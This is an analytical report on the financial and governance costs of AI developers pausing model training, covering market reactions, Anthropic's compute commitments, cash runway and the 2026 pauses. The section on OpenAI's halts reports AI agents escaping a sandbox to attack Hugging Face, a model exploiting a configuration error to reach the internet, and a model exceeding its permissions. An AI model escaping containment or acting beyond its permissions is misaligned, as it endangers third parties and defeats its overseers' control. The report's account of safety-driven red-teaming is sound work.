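| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No price | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No price | −17.1% |
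| OpenAI (futures) | No price | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No price | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Investors seem to have read R1 as news about the cost of making AI. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and said the computing to train the underlying model cost about $5.6 million. Stanford's AI Index had estimated $79 million for GPT-4. If developers could build frontier models that cheaply, they might need far fewer chips. Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day, a record, according to a news report cited by Björkegren.

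Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, and Moonshot made no comparable claim about its costs. Taboga interprets the July falls as a response to another credible supplier entering the market at existing prices. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model before K3, and MiniMax sold the only open-weight model that accepted both images and video, so K3 competed most directly with those two companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open-weight models, but they have large businesses in other fields. Alibaba's and Tencent's shares barely fell, and Xiaomi's rose by 3.9%.

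OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in either window, so their July figures come from futures (contracts that let traders bet on a later price) traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. Taboga warns that few people may trade these futures and that their returns are not directly comparable with those of ordinary shares. If the figures are taken at face value, Anthropic fell 1.8%, less than the Nasdaq 100. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, and 1.8% of that is about $17 billion, roughly the cost of a six-week delay.

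Amazon and Alphabet hold stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI, so their share prices are another hint of how open-weight releases affect AI valuations. None fell nearly as far as Zhipu's. But those stakes are a small part of much larger businesses, which can also earn money from hosting open-weight models.

None of these figures isolates the effect of a release. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. In July, chip shares were also falling generally, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga does not estimate a causal effect and notes that other news could have hidden part of the reaction or added to it.

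The July reaction may also be a poor guide to what would happen during a pause. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. Investors could reasonably have expected a new model, because Anthropic had been replacing its best models every few months. If it had announced a one-year pause beforehand, they would have been valuing a company that could not respond that way. It would have looked a little more like Zhipu, though Anthropic has far more customers with reasons to stay.

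### Whether investors overreacted

Nvidia has more than recovered from the R1 fall. It lost $589 billion, or 17% of its value, which implies that it had been worth about $3.5 trillion. In November 2026 it was reported to be worth $3.6 trillion during a slump over the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its shares rose 31.5% in one day when he returned. Its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, Taboga reports.

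The sell-off was driven by fear that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, but that had not happened by 2026. Cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, partly on models that reason at length. The price could still have been fair given what investors knew that Monday. DeepSeek had reported most of its cost figures itself, and analysts only later raised doubts about them.

Taboga concludes that open-weight models move profits from one part of the industry to another without eliminating them, though he does not call either fall an overreaction. He compares the models with the free software that spread in the 1990s. Established companies feared that it would destroy their profits, but it made the internet cheaper to build on and increased demand for databases, cloud computing and support. Microsoft, once hostile to the free operating system Linux, now supports it on its cloud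 service. The companies that lost were those whose main product had become free, and Taboga thinks AI developers that depend heavily on selling access to a model could also see their margins shrink.

Anthropic earns nearly all of its money from Claude, but it also has Claude Code, contracts with large companies and the capacity to serve millions of requests, none of which a rival can download. Moonshot's valuation suggests how much these are worth to investors. After releasing K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking to list at a valuation of about $30 billion, around 2% of Anthropic's at its own listing, although the two companies' best models had similar scores.

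### Open and closed releases in the bond market

Two dramatic events may not be typical. Björkegren studied 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, and measured their effect mainly on US government bonds. For each release he followed yields, a bond's annual return at its current price, from 15 trading days before to 15 after. Where several releases fell close together, he used a regression to estimate their separate effects.

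Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open-weight ones. The gap was statistically strong and held up in most checks, but in some the rise after open-weight releases was indistinguishable from the ordinary trend. Neither a model's test scores nor its distance from the frontier explained the gap. Among open-weight models, the effect did not differ meaningfully between Chinese and other developers.

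The reason is unclear. Open-weight models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and those companies may borrow to do it, which would push yields up. Investors may expect open-weight models to bring faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe, either of which would make people less keen to save for the distant future. Or developers may have happened to release the two kinds of model under different market conditions.

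Bond yields affect AI companies' valuations through the discount rate. If an open-weight release raised the rate for the $1.3 trillion company from 12% to 12.13%, and its profits were growing at a steady 8%, its value would fall by about 3% under the formula above. That is a loss of $41 billion, more than twice the cost of a six-week delay. But the company would bear that loss whether or not it had paused, and higher profits could offset it if yields had risen because investors expected faster growth.

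Björkegren found no firm evidence that technology shares respond differently to open-weight and closed releases. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones. Over the whole period, Google and Amazon did slightly better around open-weight releases. Many of these results were not statistically significant.

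### Anthropic's value before its listing

Anthropic's valuation more than doubled on paper in the summer of 2026 and then fell by a quarter. The figures count all shares, including those promised to employees, where the source says so.

| Date in 2026 | Basis of the figure | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| May | Price in the last private funding round | $965 billion |
| Mid-August | Figure that investors were discussing | About $2 trillion |
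| Late October | Figure expected when Anthropic filed its prospectus | About $1.5 trillion |
| The week before pricing | First price range, $70 to $78 a share | $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion |
| 18 November | Offer price, $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion |

The May figure comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and the August and October figures come from Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Only the May and October figures are prices that investors had agreed to pay. The $2 trillion was speculation before the public could buy shares, so some of the fall may have been due to fading enthusiasm.

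Yeni Şafak connects the fall to commoditization, slowing growth and price cuts. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* attributes it to a general slide in AI shares. The timing counts against commoditization as the main cause. A month after Kimi K3 came out, investors were still discussing a price double May's. Open-weight rivals did not suddenly become much stronger between August and October.

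Price cuts could explain a little over half of the fall, by a rough estimate. Anthropic lost $600 million to lower prices and discounts in the third quarter, or 3.4% of what it would otherwise have sold. If investors had expected it to keep a quarter of its revenue as profit, and assumed that the whole reduction was permanent and that costs would not fall, they would have cut their estimate of its profits by about 14%. On a $2 trillion valuation, that is about $270 billion.

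The true share is probably well below half. Anthropic's costs fell along with its prices, and some of the pressure came from closed rivals such as OpenAI. Growth seems to have slowed mainly because Anthropic's models were weaker than its competitors' that summer. But investors who took the price cuts as a sign of more to come would have lowered their valuation of the company by more than this calculation suggests.

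Some investors doubted that Anthropic could protect its profits. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, who found the opening valuation too high given "the many unknowns surrounding moats, size of market and more besides". A moat is a lasting protection against competitors. But other buyers wanted so many shares that Anthropic raised both the price and the number on sale.

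The clearest sign of worry about open-weight models came after the listing. On 23 November, when Huang returned to Nvidia, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 rose 7% while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said he would sell his holding because Huang would "drive open source models even harder", according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Drops Further Despite Tech Rally*. The 8.4-point gap was equivalent to about $135 billion of Anthropic's value, which was then some $1.6 trillion.

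Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* lists other pressures on the shares that week: doubts about spending on data centres, the large number of new shares, and complaints about how the banks had distributed them. The shares soon recovered, rising from $73.85 on 25 November to a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They rose 15.9% on 30 November alone, despite news that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. Index funds were also expected to buy around then. CNA puts the company's value at the record price at $1.63 trillion, but the share count used for the offer price would make it about $2.2 trillion.

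Analysts' price targets differed by far more than any of these swings. In late November and early December they ranged from $105 to $300 a share, or about $1.9 trillion to $5.4 trillion with all shares counted. According to one valuation analysis summarised in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*, the December price required revenue of roughly $1 trillion a year within a decade. An investor who expects that revenue has little reason to sell over a six-week delay, but good reason to sell if open-weight models make it look unreachable.

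## Fixed costs, cash and control: how long a developer could bear the loss

A company can survive a falling share price as long as it can pay its bills and its leaders keep their jobs. Anthropic has an unusually large amount of cash, and its founders hold most of the votes, so it could easily bear the losses from a short pause. But it has promised to buy far more computing than its current sales could pay for, which makes a long pause much harder to bear.

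### Bills that continue when training stops

Computing, Anthropic's largest expense, cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost half of revenue, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). Halting training would save little of this, because Anthropic buys most of its capacity under long contracts. Mint's *Explained* reports that it must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract.

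A pause of a few months might not trigger that payment. If the minimum applies to the whole period, Anthropic could use less in 2027 and more later. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, also points out that Anthropic pays only once a supplier hands over the capacity, so it doesn't yet have to pay for a data centre that is still under construction. But a pause wouldn't stop the construction, and the bills would start when the data centre opened.

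Some costs would fall. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It could let those commitments lapse. Its fees to cloud resellers would shrink along with its sales. It would still have to pay most of its roughly 5,300 staff, since it would need its researchers again when it resumed.

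### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the difference comes from what each total counts.

| Total | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Agreements that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years | $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031 |
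| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of them non-cancelable | Probably the equipment leases with Broadcom, a chipmaker |
| About $637 billion | Contracts with seven named suppliers, some of them at their maximum value | Other suppliers, and plans without a fixed price |
| About $800 billion | The same contracts, plus planned spending on chips from Google and AMD | Other suppliers |
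| $895.4 billion, later $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases | $150 billion to $175 billion of plans without a fixed price |

UA.News, relaying Fortune, dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025. But Anthropic's purchase commitments were only about $55 billion then, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), so it probably signed most of the agreements in 2026. Adding the reserved capacity to the $417 billion gives the $542 billion to $567 billion in Fortune's headlines.

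The $450 billion comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. The contracts the report names with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda add up to about $338 billion. The remaining $112 billion is close to the maximum of $120.5 billion that Anthropic could spend with SpaceX, so SpaceX probably accounts for most of it.

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the $637 billion total, which matches the sum of $161 billion for Broadcom, $120.5 billion for SpaceX, $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Adding the most that Anthropic expects to spend on further Google chips, $150 billion, and $20 billion for AMD gives $807 billion. MarketWatch calculated the same maximum, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Tom's Hardware's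 own sum was also roughly $800 billion. The MarketWatch and Tom's Hardware totals therefore include both contracts and plans that Anthropic could still drop.

Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. This total exceeds the $637 billion even though it excludes the plans, presumably because it includes smaller suppliers and long data-centre leases. Anthropic had begun signing leases for data centres that partners would build and run for it. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), only $320 billion of the $895.4 billion appears in the filing's table of contractual obligations.

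Anthropic would owe at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it used the capacity. The full fixed amount is probably much larger. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters reported in September that about 80% of an earlier total, $518 billion, was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use. If the same share applied to the November total, about $720 billion would be fixed and $180 billion cancelable.

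For a developer considering a pause, the payment dates matter more than the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest between 2031 and 2045. The payments from October 2027 to December 2030 therefore average about $117 billion a year, 1.7 times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

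OpenAI has not published a comparable schedule. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The lower figure is a spending target and covers fewer years, so it does not show that OpenAI had cancelled $800 billion of contracts. Both figures predate most of 2026's deals. The two figures still suggest that OpenAI's bills up to 2030 are at least as large as Anthropic's.

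### Putting idle training chips to work

A developer could make up for some of the lost sales by using the training chips that a pause frees to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, while training, research and internal use used about $1 billion of computing a month. If a pause let it move a fifth of that computing to paying customers, and they bought as much per dollar of computing as before, sales would rise by about $1.35 billion a month. That is nearly as much as the $1.4 billion a month that Anthropic would lose, under the erosion estimate, once open-weight models had caught up.

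Meritz Securities, a South Korean brokerage, has estimated the same trade-off for OpenAI. It put the inference sales forgone during about ten weeks of training GPT-6 Astra at $1.21 billion or more. At that rate, six weeks without training would free enough capacity for about $730 million in sales, nearly twice Anthropic's loss from a six-week pause under the erosion estimate. The two companies differ, but a short pause might cost very little if customers were waiting for the capacity.

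According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic bought the expensive short-term computing in the third quarter because demand had exceeded what it could supply. During a pause, it could use its own training chips instead. Replacing half of the short-term capacity would save $2.5 billion a quarter, more than four times its operating loss. But the chips that replaced rented ones couldn't also be used to generate new sales.

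The offset from extra sales depends on unmet demand, which gradually shrinks during a pause. At the start, some customers want more Claude than they can get. As rivals catch up, those customers take their extra work elsewhere, and eventually the developer has more chips than it needs to serve its customers. The extra sales are therefore largest in the first weeks, when the losses are smallest, and may disappear if the pause lasts a year.

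A cluster designed for training can also be an expensive way to answer customers' requests, because developers train large models on thousands of chips joined by very fast connections, which most inference doesn't need. This is probably a smaller problem for Anthropic than for some developers. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and UA.News reports that its own software distributes work among them. Amazon's Rainier data centres both train and run Anthropic's models.

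Falling prices weaken the offset even if demand does not fall. If Anthropic had to halve its prices, each dollar of computing would bring in $3.40, and it would have to move twice as many chips to replace the same lost sales. Offering a lot of extra capacity might itself push prices down.

A developer could also rent out its spare chips. SpaceX, whose AI unit competes with Anthropic, is doing this on a large scale, under contracts that give Anthropic capacity on SpaceX's Nvidia chips. But if a developer paused for safety reasons and rented its chips to a rival, the training might simply move to that rival.

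### How long the cash would last

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion of cash and another $19.3 billion of short-term investments, nearly $132 billion in all. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so it had used less than $10 billion of investors' money. Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger reserves, according to Understanding AI. Anthropic's total was about the same at the end of September.

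Anthropic's operating result is a poor guide to how long this money would last. Its operating loss was $567 million in the third quarter, and at that rate the cash would last 58 years. Without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations, it would have made an operating profit. The danger comes from later bills, which Anthropic expected to pay once it was a much larger business.

In the second quarter, Anthropic's costs other than computing took about 43 cents of each dollar of sales, leaving 57 cents for computing. The table uses this split to estimate how much cash Anthropic would need under four assumptions about sales from October 2026. The last column adds about $105 billion from the share sale. This includes the $79.4 billion Anthropic is expected to receive, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and the $26 billion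 placement with business partners described by Observer, if it went ahead as planned.

| Sales from October 2026 | Cash used in the first year | Cash used in each later year | Cash in hand runs out | With the share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs's forecast, one year late | $28 billion | $40 billion in the second, none after that | Never | Never |
| Flat at $67.8 billion a year | $32 billion | $79 billion | Early 2029 | Spring 2030 |
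| 35% lower, at $44 billion a year | $46 billion | $92 billion | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| None | $71 billion | $117 billion | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 |

With no sales, Anthropic could meet its compute commitments for about 18 months from the cash it already held. That row of the table also leaves out staff and other costs, so it is a limit rather than a realistic case. The table spreads the payments after September 2027 evenly, but they probably start lower and rise, which would make the money last a little longer. It also counts pay in shares as cash.

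A pause of six weeks or six months would therefore not threaten Anthropic's survival. Even a one-year pause looks affordable if growth resumes afterwards, because a one-year delay to Goldman's forecast would use about $68 billion, roughly half the cash Anthropic held before the listing. Anthropic would be in serious trouble if its sales never recovered, because it would need about $206 billion in annual sales, three times the third-quarter pace, to cover average payments of $117 billion. Understanding AI likewise concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

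Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned its computing around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of the outcomes it expected, EconoTimes reports. That plan should leave some room for a pause. But Anthropic's purchase commitments have since grown from $55 billion to $314 billion, and the 2025 low-growth case may not have included a year without new models.

### Pressure from lenders, investors and staff

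Anthropic would have to raise money long before its cash ran out. It warned in its prospectus that it may need new financing "sooner than expected". Selling $50 billion of new shares would give buyers about 3% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but about 6% if a pause had halved the valuation. Existing shareholders would dislike the extra dilution, but it would hardly be an emergency. Because of its listing, Anthropic is also unlikely to need such a sale for several years.

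Debt could become expensive sooner. Blackstone, an investment firm, expects credit agencies to rate Anthropic BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Digitec. Some of Anthropic's debt was trading at a yield of around 8.5%, thezvi reports. If investors began to doubt its growth and demanded one percentage point more in interest, borrowing $50 billion would cost another $500 million a year.

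Some of Anthropic's lenders are also its suppliers. UA.News reports that $42 billion in financing is available from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Amazon releases its share in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. If Anthropic responded to a pause by adding capacity more slowly, it could lose access to Amazon's money just as its sales weakened. Keeping to the schedule would avoid this but leave Anthropic with more unused chips.

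Staff might react faster than lenders. Employees held options on 1.77 billion shares, roughly a tenth of the company with all shares counted. An option lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price, so its value can fall much more steeply than the share price. If the share price fell 16%, from $83 to $70, the gain on an option to buy at $60 would fall 57%, from $23 to $10. Rivals that were still training models could offer better pay and more interesting work. Losing key researchers would do more lasting damage than a bad quarter, because they would take knowledge that Anthropic needed to restart.

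Anthropic's charitable arrangements are another reason to care about its share price. A subsidiary set up for public benefit will own nearly 5% of the company, and the board may give it up to 2% more after each 50% rise in the share price, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The founders have also made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares. Even people who want nothing for themselves may worry that a pause would leave less money for the causes they support.

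### Who can decide to keep pausing

Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to resume training. The seven founders together hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mint reports that four of the seven can decide an ordinary matter, and that founders can sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing their say. Google and Amazon, the suppliers with the most obvious interest in Anthropic using a lot of computing, own non-voting shares.

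The founders do not fully control the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints a majority of the directors and can remove them. The trust could therefore back a pause that cost shareholders a lot of money, and its directors could press for one that the founders opposed. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi, who also thinks it looks more like a general governance body than a safety one.

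Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors a legal defence for an expensive pause, but it does not oblige them to choose one. They could also decide against a pause, arguing that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to influence how others develop AI. In a message on the day of the listing, Amodei wrote, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The voting structure makes that promise easier to keep, though the founders could also use their votes to refuse a pause that outside shareholders wanted.

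Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. Microsoft and other investors can't vote out the board, so on paper OpenAI is as well protected as Anthropic. But OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter while Anthropic made its first operating profit, and Altman has said that OpenAI will not list its shares in 2026. OpenAI depends more than Anthropic on private investors, who can refuse to put in more money without a vote.

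OpenAI's history shows that a board with formal control can be unable to enforce its decisions. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the dispute put at risk a planned deal that would have let employees sell some of their shares. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Anthropic's founders would be in a stronger position if they chose to pause, because they both run the company and hold the votes. Staff who resisted would have to turn against the people who hired them. A pause imposed by the trust against the founders' wishes would be much more like the situation at OpenAI in 2023.

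## What happened to the companies that paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted work on new models in 2026, and Anthropic also temporarily stopped selling one model. Neither company stopped all its research into more capable models, and both kept earning money throughout.

| Interruption | What stopped | How long | What stayed on sale | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | All existing models | Faster sales growth |
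| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | All existing models | Flat revenue in October and November |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | No release; GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November | GPT-6 Astra and older models | The same flat revenue |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Sales of one model | 18 days | Other Claude models | Effect on customers unclear |
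| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | All Claude models | A 15.9% rise in its shares that day |

### OpenAI's two training halts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

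Customers had little reason to notice the halts. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so soon after the halt that it had probably done most of the training before it. Press reports in mid-August put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at more than $40 billion. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, later put the figure at close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Annual recurring revenue therefore grew by up to a quarter in about seven weeks, a period that overlapped with both halts.

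Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported a much higher figure, nearly $70 billion, on 29 September. If that figure was correct and used the same measure as Friar's, OpenAI lost about $20 billion of annualized revenue within weeks, but nobody has reported such a loss. Friar's figure is more reliable because she gave it on the record, and the $70 billion may be a different measure.

OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October. This halt therefore went further than August's, because OpenAI's own researchers also lost the use of its best models for much of their work.

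OpenAI spent its 11-day pause having teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. One was a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose that it had resumed training until 23 October, about three weeks after the restart, so customers who followed the news could have believed until then that it was still paused.

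OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, both during the 11-day halt. Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. Despite the halts, OpenAI's share of spending on Vercel's gateway was higher in the November report than in December 2025.

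### A shelved model and two flat months

On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Withholding a nearly ready model should affect sales sooner than halting training, because customers miss an upgrade they would have had within weeks.

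OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, according to Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. That was 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, which was therefore about $62 billion.

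People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the main reason for the stall was the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2. The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, makes the same connection. But GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of the two-month stall, so it can't explain why revenue did not grow in October. The absence of GPT-6.1 might explain it. Anthropic's run rate grew by 14% that month, so demand for AI in general had not dried up.

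There are other possible reasons. Sales had surged after GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and some growth may have come early. Opus 5.5 was also a strong competitor. Then, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, it mistakenly deducted too little from most users' allowances for each request. Gupta reports that the correction made subscribers use up their allowances 40% faster with GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster with GPT-6.2 Sol. Before the correction, heavy users had less need to buy extra credits, which may have held down revenue in late November.

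If GPT-6.1 would have brought OpenAI up to its internal outlook, withholding it was costing the company about $1 billion a month by the end of November. That estimate is probably too high, because companies set ambitious targets, the quarter had a month left, and a model that exceeded its permissions might have driven customers away. But this is the only case in 2026 that resembles the delayed-growth estimates' assumption that sales stay flat until a better model arrives.

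OpenAI could afford to pause. It reported more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter, and it had a growing advertising business, which depends more on how many people use ChatGPT than on having the best model. Friar said that on the Monday after Thanksgiving, a busy shopping day, advertising revenue briefly reached an annualized $3 billion, about 6% of the company's total.

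Investors also kept talking to OpenAI during the September halt. On 29 September, four days after OpenAI disclosed the pause, Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI later reduced the amount to around $20 billion, and the latest financing valued it at $1.25 trillion, 11% below the original target. Hindustan Times attributes investors' growing concern to the company's finances and to nervousness about AI shares. OpenAI loses far more money than Anthropic on lower revenue, and has committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. The pause may have made it harder to raise money, but these problems would have existed without it.

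### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Unlike OpenAI's halts, the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 took away a model that customers could already buy. Whatever its cause, a suspension like this should reduce sales immediately, while a training delay takes months to affect customers.

The revenue at risk was limited. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens in Ramp's July sample, and perhaps 10 to 15% of the spending because of its high price. Customers who lost Fable could still switch to Opus.

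Fable's usage figures can't show how many customers left because of the suspension, since users were also switching to the cheaper Opus 5 that summer. Fable still kept a substantial following. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, cites Ramp data in which Claude Fable received about 8% of businesses' AI spending, compared with 13% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Anthropic delays its next model

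On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what people intend and value. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay.

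Anthropic had not begun to train its next model when it paused, although the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, could suggest that it was holding back a finished product. Every existing Claude model stayed on sale, including Fable 5.2, which was three weeks old. Customers will notice the delay only when the new model comes out later than it otherwise would have, so the pause could not have affected sales in November or December.

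Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. On those figures, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over OpenAI or Google, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace also applies to the delayed work, a six-week delay now loses as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025.

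Moving staff may slow Anthropic more than the delay itself. Nolan reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, to work indefinitely on safety and security. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This second group is only about 2% of its employees but presumably a much larger share of its researchers. The model would still be late if the remaining teams had too few people to train it in January.

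Anthropic also began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If a developer produced a new generation every four months and could do nothing else while it waited, 14 days would lengthen each cycle by about 12%, and 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75%. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

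Amodei offered a limited delay while asking Congress to slow the whole industry. He did not present either step as a pause in AI development, which he called "infeasible and undesirable".

### Why Anthropic's shares rose that day

Anthropic's shares rose from $91.88 to $106.45 on 30 November. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* cites an estimate that this added about $190 billion to the company's value. The rise is weak evidence that investors did not expect the delay to badly damage Anthropic, because so much else happened that day.

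A short delay can explain why the shares did not fall much. If investors had expected only that all of Anthropic's profits would arrive six weeks late, they would have marked the company down by about 1.4%. Without that markdown, the shares would have risen 17.5% instead of 15.9%, a difference too small to detect.

Many investors also knew from the prospectus that Anthropic had put off training a new model. If this was the same model, buyers had already taken the delay into account when they paid $83 a share, and the news on 30 November was mostly the January date and the transfer of staff.

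Hope of an industry-wide slowdown would be a better reason to buy, since Anthropic would lose less business if its rivals slowed down too. But a general slowdown would hurt companies that sell chips and data-centre capacity, and shares in the chip company Broadcom and the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius rose that day, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. The other figures below come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026).

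| Company or index | Change on 30 November |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | +15.9% |
| Palo Alto Networks (cybersecurity) | +10.1% |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | +8.3% |
| Alphabet | +7.4% |
| Micron and SK Hynix (memory chips) | More than +6% |
| Nvidia | +1.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.5% |
| S&P 500 | +0.7% |

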